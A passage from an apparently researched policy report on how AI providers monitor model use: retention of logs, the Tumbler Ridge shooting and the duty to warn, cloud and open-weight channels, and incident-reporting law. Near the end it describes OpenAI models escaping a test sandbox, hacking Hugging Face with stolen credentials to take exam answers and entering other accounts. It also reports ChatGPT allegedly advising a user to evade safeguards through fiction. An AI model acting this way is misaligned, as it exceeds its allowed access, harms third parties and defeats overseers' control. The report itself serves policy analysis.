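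The law affects how providers design monitoring, but doesn't make it impossible. In the billion conversations above, the second check cuts the number of harmless conversations that people read from about a million to about 10,000. Better classifiers thus protect privacy and catch more abuse for the same effort. Privacy and catching abuse conflict more directly over how long to keep the logs. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days, and a group spreads its preparations over three months, a reviewer who finds the last message can't read the first. But deletion also protects millions of people from leaks, curious employees and court orders. As a compromise, a provider can keep flagged conversations longer than others, or keep the classifier's scores and delete the text.

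Other laws may require companies to keep data rather than delete it. Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would require operators to preserve content that incites violence or terrorism for a year after they remove it, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The law firm lists this mainly among the duties of social media services, but a company with users in both Canada and the EU may have to reconcile such a duty with EU rules on deletion.

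Confidentiality can rule out monitoring. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing, and Anthropic leaves these customers out of Clio even in safety investigations. A doctor who pastes a patient's letter into an ordinary consumer account has no such contract, and may have broken a professional duty before the provider does anything.

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data when necessary to protect someone's life, so privacy law does not stop a provider from calling the police about a credible threat to kill. It gives much less guidance on when a threat is credible or whether the provider has to call.

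### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were children. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's policy chief, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter of 26 February to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected her account in June 2025. Human reviewers decided to ban her but not to tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. She later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system for recognising banned users who return.

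The monitoring in June 2025 mostly worked. The classifier flagged content, and people read it and closed the account. Owen and Hayes (2026) report more than one automated flag that month in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers. Staff debated whether to go to the police. British Columbia alleges that some of them recommended it and that the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has tested this allegation.

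OpenAI's monitoring failed to connect the second account to the banned one. The case also shows that a ban does little to stop someone who wants to come back, because the user returned with a new account that didn't carry the old one's history of flags.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring accounts to the police to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. DW reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not having alerted the police, and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

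In March the minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would bring Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into the review of high-risk cases. He also asked the company to re-examine earlier suspicious cases, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had agreed, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols*. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all the company's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). So an outside body can at least inspect the threshold, which nobody outside OpenAI could question in June 2025.

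#### What the courts have to decide

Victims and their families are suing OpenAI in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooter. Global News reported a total of 37 claims in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September 2026, arguing that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, The Canadian Press).

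OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It filed the motion some weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company argues that it had no legal duty to report the user, and in particular that it did not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision of California's Supreme Court, under which therapists must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously endangers.

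The comparison with therapists is a poor fit in some ways. A therapist has examined the patient, often for months, and is trained to judge a threat, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had a transcript from a stranger. If the company's letter is right, they also had no named victim to warn. A court that imposed the full duty might have to extend it to every service where people write about violence.

But OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge conversations and thought them serious enough to close the account. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. It can't rely on that argument as easily for Tumbler Ridge. The court could find a duty that begins only when a human reviewer has judged conversations to be that serious, which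 would not require anyone to monitor more than they do now.

The content of the conversations is also disputed. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) takes these figures from the motion. They are a good sign for the model's refusals but a worse one for the monitoring, because a check on accounts should notice hundreds of refusals to one person. The magazine Mother Jones, however, reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If that is correct, she was using the ambiguity that already makes violent role-play hard to classify.

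OpenAI also says that after ChatGPT gave her a series of cautious answers in late 2025, she complained about the new version and said she would use another company's model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Stricter safeguards at one provider may therefore send a dangerous user to a competitor that doesn't know about the earlier flags.

Privacy has been an issue in the case itself. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history. The company later asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, provincial privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal.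 She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT at all, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling gives providers less reason to fear that calling the police would break that law, although it concerned sealing documents and did not decide the duty to warn.

#### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI had to decide whether to report the account without knowing, as anyone judging the decision now does, that it belonged to a future killer. The reviewers saw the account among others, and no public figures show how many. Suppose, for illustration, that they see 2,000 accounts a year with comparable descriptions of violence, and that two of these users go on to attack someone. Reporting all 2,000 would give the police 1,998 reports about people who were never going to hurt anybody. Some of those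 people would be writers, some would be ill, and a visit from armed officers could itself end badly.

The calculation doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, however. The police can check things the company can't, such as whether the person has access to a gun or has made threats elsewhere. A report can lead to a phone call to a parent instead of a raid. And 2,000 reports a year, spread over many countries, would be manageable. Reporting is much easier to justify at this stage than it would be for the million raw flags from a classifier, because people have already read the conversations.

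Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The article does not require companies to search for such information, which limits the intrusion on users but gives companies another reason to monitor less.

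Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbots to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, or to harm themselves. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The bill would not require companies to notify the police, but they would have to disclose their criteria and procedures for doing so, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). An interruption is much milder than a police visit, so companies can accept far more false alarms. But the requirement would have done little about a user who called her plans fiction.

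Critics object to the bill for opposing reasons. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for technology law, wants enforceable obligations because OpenAI had not yet turned its promises into concrete plans. Both concerns are reasonable, and a narrow duty would partly address them. It could apply once a trained reviewer has found a serious threat, and protect a company that reports in good faith but turns out to be wrong.

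Canada is not close to imposing such a duty. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on the bill from mid-November. The minister responsible cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). DLA Piper expects that even if the bill passes quickly, the law could take years to come fully into force, because most of the detail depends on later regulations. Until then, each provider decides which conversations to report to the police.

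## Where the provider cannot see how its model is used

Classifiers, Clio and human reviewers work best on stored conversations, which a provider can count on having only from its own app. Much of a model's use happens elsewhere. A software firm may build a product on the provider's API, rent the same model from a cloud company, or download an open-weight model and run it on a machine in a hospital. Each arrangement limits what the provider can see in a different way, and the limits are often contractual rather than technical.

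### Five channels

If the triage firm uses the ordinary API, the provider receives every patient's message along with the firm's standing instructions, so it could in principle find the instruction to keep the urgent queue short. But messages from thousands of patients arrive under one customer account. The provider can't count flagged messages per person, as it can in its own app, unless the firm attaches a code identifying the user to each request.

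Providers see less of how their models are used through the other channels. The table draws on two documents. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* covers the company's most capable models. *Data retention*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers Bedrock, the platform on which AWS rents out models from many providers.

| Channel | Who holds the logs | What the terms allow | Who can cut off access |
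|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider | Storage and safety review | The provider, one account at a time |
| Ordinary API | The provider | Storage and safety review, for 30 days with Anthropic's most capable models | The provider, but blocking the firm stops the product for every hospital |
| API with zero data retention | Nobody, once the model has answered | Automatic checks during the request, no later search | The provider, usually on thinner evidence |
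| Cloud platform (Amazon's terms) | AWS | Up to 30 days' storage for some models, review by AWS, nothing passed to the provider | AWS |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | No access for the provider, though a licence may forbid some uses | Nobody, except by legal action against a known user |

Anthropic says its 30-day rule also covers customers on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, including those who had zero data retention there. Its page on *Covered models* states that the policies apply on whichever platform the model is used.

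### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, nobody stores a customer's inputs and outputs after processing. Banks and hospitals want this because messages that aren't stored can't leak later. A classifier can still score and block exchanges as they happen, but the provider gives up slower work such as human review, comparing messages sent weeks apart, and searching old traffic when a new kind of abuse is discovered.

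To keep some view of how its strongest models were used, Anthropic required 30 days of data storage for them on every platform from 9 June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, although Anthropic would log any human access and would not train on the data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports business customers' objection that they could hardly use the models with sensitive information.

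On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The company says it can offer protection equivalent to zero retention and still police malicious use (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Customers must store the data where Anthropic's systems can check it for misuse, but they can use their own cloud accounts and retention policies. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August (The Stack, *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*). Anthropic's customers can also choose fully automated review and hold the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic charges nothing for the scheme, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). By 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their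 own servers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026).

This arrangement lets the provider search a log without holding it, and a hospital's lawyers may object much more to the provider holding the log than to it searching the log. But a customer with a short retention period could limit how far back a search can go, and if no person reads the flagged conversations, nobody corrects the classifier's mistakes. The changeover also left a gap, because eligible customers got plain zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system reached them.

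Microsoft correctly said in 2025 that regulated customers resist monitoring. But the events of 2026 show that a provider whose model is in demand can change the terms on several clouds at once. It may have to reverse some of those changes within three months if enough customers complain.

### When a cloud company hosts the model

A provider whose model runs on Amazon Bedrock normally sees none of the traffic. AWS's *Data protection* explains that Amazon copies the provider's software into deployment accounts, one per provider in each region. Amazon's staff own and run these accounts and the provider can't enter them, so it can't see the logs, prompts or answers.

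Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* argues that regulated companies and European organisations used Bedrock instead of going straight to the provider because of this separation. The article protested a change in June 2026. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* shows that the terms at that time included a setting that let Amazon share customers' data with providers, and that some models were available only to customers who accepted it. The setting still exists, but Amazon no longer shares data under it and instead does the reviewing that providers demand.

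How much traffic Amazon stores depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and that its staff may read what a classifier flags. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt until 31 December 2026. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic, and for OpenAI's open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, it does not keep even that. An open-weight model can therefore go unmonitored even when a large company hosts it, although an abuser could run the model elsewhere anyway.

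If the triage firm has set its account to zero retention and calls Claude Fable 5, Bedrock refuses the request. The firm can apply for an exception, accept the storage, or switch to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose traffic Amazon doesn't keep. This policy makes some sense for preventing cyberattacks, because the models that could do the most damage are monitored most closely. It may be counterproductive for triage, because a hospital with strict confidentiality rules could end up with a weaker model, which may make more mistakes, and no stored record of its answers outside the hospital.

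Amazon can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer its questions, so the ransomware group could lose access to Bedrock. But Amazon stores this traffic to detect abuse, and a wrong urgency rating is not abuse, so a classifier that looks for hacking will not flag it. The 30 days of logs that Anthropic keeps for "trust and safety purposes" have the same limitation. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem in monitoring. In the hospital case, the software firm, Amazon and the provider each hold part of the record and have reasons not to share it.

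### What complete logs leave out

Even if the provider had every word that passed through the triage assistant, it wouldn't know whether the nurse overruled a rating or what happened to the patient.

More records don't solve the problem. In the invented figures below, the provider's logs contain only the first two rows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Described chest pain | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rated urgent | 3,000 | 2,000 |
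| Had a heart attack | 400 | 250 |
| Had a heart attack and were rated urgent | 380 | 200 |
| Share of heart attacks rated urgent | 95% | 80% |

The provider can see from the first two rows that the assistant rates women as urgent less often than men. That could be a fault, or it could be correct, since fewer of the women had heart attacks. The first two rows could have been the same even if the assistant had caught 240 of the women's 250 heart attacks, or 96%, which is slightly better than its rate for men. The provider would need the hospital's diagnoses to tell whether the assistant is fair or dangerous.

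Logs are better evidence when the text is part of the harm. A request for ransomware is suspicious whatever happens next. An agent's log also records the commands it sent and the replies from other computers, so it may clearly show a break-in, though not what the thieves later did with the data. Full access to logs would therefore help a provider much more with misuse than with bad advice.

### Following an open-weight model

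A provider of downloaded weights doesn't have even the first two rows. It has to rely on indirect signs of use.

Download counts are the easiest evidence to get, because the site that distributes the weights records them. They show interest in a model, and a sudden jump may be worth investigating. But they don't measure use. A hosting company can download a model once and serve a million people with it, while one team's automated tests may download the same file a thousand times a week. The counts also leave out copies that people share through other sites or on a disk.

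Records of derived models are more informative. On platforms such as Hugging Face, people who upload a modified model can name the one they started from. The original provider can use these records to find versions to download and test, such as one trained on medical texts or one advertised as no longer refusing anything. If an uploader doesn't name the original, the provider can compare the two models' parameters, because light further training leaves most of them close to their old values. This comparison doesn't work if somebody has trained a different model on the original's answers. The provider also can't inspect private versions, and a firm that has trained a model on hospital records will probably keep it private.

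Users post on public forums about what they have built, faults they have found and ways to get around refusals. A provider that reads these forums can learn of a new workaround within hours, but it will mostly hear from hobbyists and programmers. Nurses are unlikely to report a model's triage error on a developers' forum, and careful criminals use closed groups.

One way to fingerprint a model's outputs is with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The software that picks each word slightly favours some over others, and anyone with the right key can detect this in a long enough text. A watermark could show, for example, that hundreds of propaganda articles came from the same model. But people who run a downloaded model control the software that picks the words, so they can switch this kind of watermark off. They can also have another model reword the text.

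The second form of fingerprint is a specific answer that the provider trains the model to give to a secret question. If a product gives that answer, it probably uses the provider's model. The provider must already suspect the product and be able to query it, so this method does not work for an assistant on a hospital's internal network. Further training may also remove the behavior. Both forms can identify a model but cannot show that it has hurt anyone.

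Outside research is the only substitute available for the lower rows of the table. Researchers can scan the internet for servers that offer the model openly, survey companies about what they use, or work with a hospital to compare the assistant's ratings with later diagnoses. Such studies are slow and cover few places. Hospitals that let researchers in may also be better run than those that don't, which would make the results look too good.

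Together, these methods could still be useful. A provider might discover that a medical version of its model is popular, test it, find that it underestimates the severity of women's symptoms, and publish a warning, though it would not know which hospitals use that version.

### Recall and staged release

A downloaded model is a set of files on somebody else's computer. The provider can remove the model from its own page, ask other platforms to do the same and publish a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. If it built in a check that contacted its servers, users who control the software could remove the check. The provider also can't notify everyone who has a copy of the weights, because nobody has a list of those people.

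The same problem led the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to look for ways to act earlier. NTIA's *Recommendations*, from its 2024 report on open-weight models, warns that once such a model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability completely from circulation. Restrictions therefore work best before release. The agency didn't think the evidence justified restrictions at the time, and argued that a ban would prevent people from gathering better evidence. It wanted the government to define indicators for each risk, set thresholds in advance and consider intervening when an indicator crossed one. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

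A provider cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but it can delay that step by releasing the model in stages. It first gives the model to testers, then offers it through its own API, where it can keep logs and withdraw the model, and publishes the weights last. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot did something like this. Moonshot put the model on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November.

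Twelve days are enough to find some faults. If the API handled a million requests a day, a failure that occurs once in a million requests would appear about 12 times. The provider would not see a harm that develops over months, or the plans of someone who is waiting for the weights in order to remove the safeguards. It can partly make up for this by trying to remove the safeguards itself before release and testing what the model will then do. It also needs to be willing to cancel the last stage, which is harder once it has announced a date.

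Experience with closed models can provide a longer warning. NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this gap from a common index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, up from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

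The abuse that companies find on their hosted models in September is therefore a rough forecast of what people could do with downloaded weights in December, when companies cannot stop them by closing their accounts. Three months may be long enough to repair known flaws in hospital software, but it is very short for passing a law, which is a good reason to publish misuse reports quickly. The forecast is incomplete, however, because benchmark scores combine many abilities, and an open-weight model may catch up sooner in some than in others.

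### When a modifier becomes a provider

If the triage firm trains an open-weight model further on medical records, it may know more about the result than the original provider does, so it could make sense for the provider's legal duties to pass to the firm. The AI Act's recitals allow for this but limit a modifier's duties to the modification. In *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain* (2024), Bertuzzi warned that this could bring anyone who altered a model within the Act's scope, and doubted that the AI Office could supervise so many companies.

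The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 avoided most of that problem. A modifier counts as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

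The triage firm would fall far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of one), so further training of a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of medical notes takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. If the original training took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, almost 17,000 times as many as the firm used.

Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite experiments in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a Llama model. They also point out that a modifier can raise the risk unintentionally by improving an ability that also has harmful uses. A small change of this kind leaves the modifier far below the threshold. The original provider can't predict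 every modification, and the modifier may know too little about the original model to assess the result. Williams and colleagues therefore discuss rules for both modifiers and original developers. At the time, the AI Office expected the Act to cover very few modifiers.

The high threshold spares thousands of small firms paperwork that would seldom reveal anything, but it often leaves nobody with a provider's duty to monitor the modified model itself. The firm will have to monitor its finished triage assistant once the high-risk rules apply, but someone who publishes a version without safeguards and builds no product from it may have no duty to monitor it.

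### What companies disclose about use

Outsiders can't inspect providers' logs, so they depend on what providers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular facts. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter, which may account for part of the fall.

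Scores were among the lowest for usage data, such as how much people use a model and for what, and for impact, which covers the products that use the model and who their users are. Companies disclosed somewhat more about monitoring after release, such as their policies for reporting misuse and flaws. The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies satisfied.

| Company | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
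|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| Google | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The Index measures what companies disclose, so DeepSeek may do some monitoring despite its zeros, and IBM's score of 100% doesn't prove that its monitoring works. IBM, Meta and DeepSeek all released the weights of the models in question, yet their scores are far apart, so open weights don't explain the differences. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on the company's choices. A provider of open weights could at least publish its download counts and the uses it knows of.

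However, IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to other businesses, also reported that they lack information from deployers about how heavily people use their models and for what. They could score highly despite this gap because a company can be open about everything it knows even when it knows little. Their reports support the providers' objection better than Microsoft's papers did, because neither company had a poor score to excuse.

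Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, summarises a more recent review with similar findings. The non-profit Partnership on AI examined more than 150 documents on 13 providers, most of which the Index also covers. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use the models and how the models might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

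## Incident reports from deployers and notices to them

When a provider can't see how people use its model, others who can see it may report what went wrong. In the hospital example, the provider's logs contain at most what patients typed and how the assistant rated them, while the hospital knows who had a heart attack. Microsoft argued that providers should only have to act on such reports. That would be enough if most serious failures led to a report and the provider could trace each one to its cause.

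### What Commitment 9 requires

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's safety chapter covers serious incidents. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A single fatal triage error can therefore be a serious incident, even though one hospital's errors don't amount to a systemic risk.

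Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents as well as wait for reports of them. They must consider the same eleven methods as for monitoring, and also check police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for downstream providers, modifiers and users to report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". This condition weakens the measure, because a provider without a channel could claim it has nothing to tell them about.

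Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information that a provider must record and report. The first seven belong in an initial report, and the deadline for it depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

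The count starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, points out that the form has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts that this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because a recital in a voluntary code can't stop the family of a patient who died from using the report in court.

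### Deadlines under other laws

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets separate reporting rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When the count starts |
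|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Model provider to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Provider learns of its model's involvement |
| Article 73 (high-risk systems) | System provider to the national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure and widespread breaches, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Provider learns of the incident |
| California | Developer to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer discovers the incident |
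| New York (from 2027) | Developer to the state | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident has occurred |

*EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a guide for software companies, gives the Article 73 reporting deadlines, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives California's deadline as 15 days. Under Article 73, a company must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the incident and its system, or finds such a link reasonably likely. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the first report may be incomplete.

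In the hospital example, Article 73 would apply to the software firm only after the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the firm already has to report a death within ten days under Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

New York's deadline is the shortest for most incidents, but the state laws cover far fewer incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Two of those three apply to even a single death or injury, but only if it involves stolen weights or loss of control over a model. The other requires a catastrophe as California's law defines it. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer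 in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A wrong triage rating fits none of these categories, so a developer could learn of the patient's death and not have to report it in any of the three states.

### A death in the emergency department

Suppose a hospital's software gives a woman with chest pain a low urgency rating, and she waits for hours and dies that night. The hospital first blames crowding. Forty days later, a doctor reviewing several deaths notices the rating and suspects the software.

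If the hospital tells the software firm at once and the firm immediately tells the model's provider, the provider has ten days to report, so the AI Office may first hear of the death on day 50. If the firm spends three weeks on its own investigation first, the AI Office might not hear until day 71, and the provider would still have met its deadline. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require the hospital to inform the firm and the authorities immediately when it identifies a serious incident. But Article 73 doesn't require the firm to tell the model's provider, so whether it does depends on their contract or on goodwill.

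Evidence also disappears during the delay. A provider that keeps API traffic for 30 days will have deleted the exchange ten days before anyone suspected it. A provider with zero data retention will never have stored it. If the hospital kept logs, they may be the only record left.

| Item in the report | Can the provider supply it alone? |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | No, the hospital has them |
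| 2. Harm and victim | No |
| 3. Chain of events | Only its model's part, if a log survives |
| 4. Model involved | Usually, from the firm's account |
| 5. Material that shows the model's involvement | Only its own logs, if they survive |
| 6. Its response | Yes |
| 7. What it recommends to the authorities | Yes |
| 8. Root cause, with the inputs and outputs | No |
| 9. Related patterns from its monitoring | Yes, as far as it has monitored |

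The provider can complete four of the nine items alone, and only three of the seven due within ten days. The Code lets it record the others as missing, so a report can be on time without four of those seven items. Whether it becomes useful depends on what the hospital and the firm add later.

### Why the cause is hard to assign

The eighth item, the root cause, is hard to determine even if everyone cooperates. Suppose the firm and the provider reconstruct the case and run it a thousand times, because the model's answers vary. Under the same conditions as that night, the assistant rates the woman's urgency too low in 30% of the runs. If they remove the firm's instruction to keep the urgent queue short, the share falls to 6%. If they keep the instruction but add her earlier heart trouble, which the hospital's database failed to supply, it falls to 8%. A rested nurse would have caught nine out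 of ten of the low ratings.

On these invented figures, removing the instruction would have cut the risk by 80%, complete data by 73%, and a rested nurse by 90%. These reductions add up to 243%, so they can't be shares of the blame. They overlap because the death depended on a combination of failures, and correcting any one of them would probably have prevented it. Each party can therefore truthfully point to another's mistake. If a newer model rates the same case correctly almost every time, the firm and the hospital can also point to the provider.

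The reruns are still worth doing, because the firm learns that it should now delete the instruction. But they require the model version that answered on the night of the death, with the same filters and settings, and the provider may have since changed or withdrawn it.

A death is a clear event, but harm can also build up from many small tasks, as in the espionage campaign in which attackers gave Claude innocent-looking pieces of work. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that the draft guidelines on Article 73 don't clearly cover such harm. Because of the same gap, a fault in the triage model could go unreported. If a thousand women each wait twenty minutes longer than they should, perhaps none of the delays counts as serious harm. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the first purpose of reporting as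 an early warning system to reveal harmful patterns.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known incident so far happened inside a provider's laboratory. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and had cut the models off from the internet, except for an internal service that fetched software packages.

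The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws to run their own code on its servers, and took the answers from its production database. OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data.

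Saunders relays a Reuters chronology in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI's staff noticed clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke around 20 July. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement that weekend, the Code's five-day reporting deadline fell on 23 or 24 July, up to 13 days after the break-in began. OpenAI made its public statement before that deadline. It also reported the incident to the AI Office.

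Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself, but couldn't tell whose model was behind it. According to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events, and its chief executive suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI later confirmed the source. Even a victim with excellent records may therefore not know which provider to notify, and a hospital attacked by an agent would probably know less.

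#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* explains. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype. If a future escape involves only a model that its provider never intended to release, the provider could argue that it has no duty to report.

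Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute rejects this reading. He told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. His view fits the Act's purpose better, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not OpenAI planned to sell the model. The Code also partly supports his view, since its signatories promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and no court has decided the question. Constantin, citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office has been looking into the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

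American law is no clearer. KQED reports that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, which OpenAI's was not. They still doubt that the incident was reportable, mainly because it may not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. More broadly, they object that a company often can't know whether a model deceived it until someone has investigated, and reports are supposed to provide the information for that investigation. They propose requiring reports of events that are unexpected or reveal a failure of safeguards, even if nobody is harmed. If reporting quickly would interfere with stopping an attack, the company could send a short notice first and the details later.

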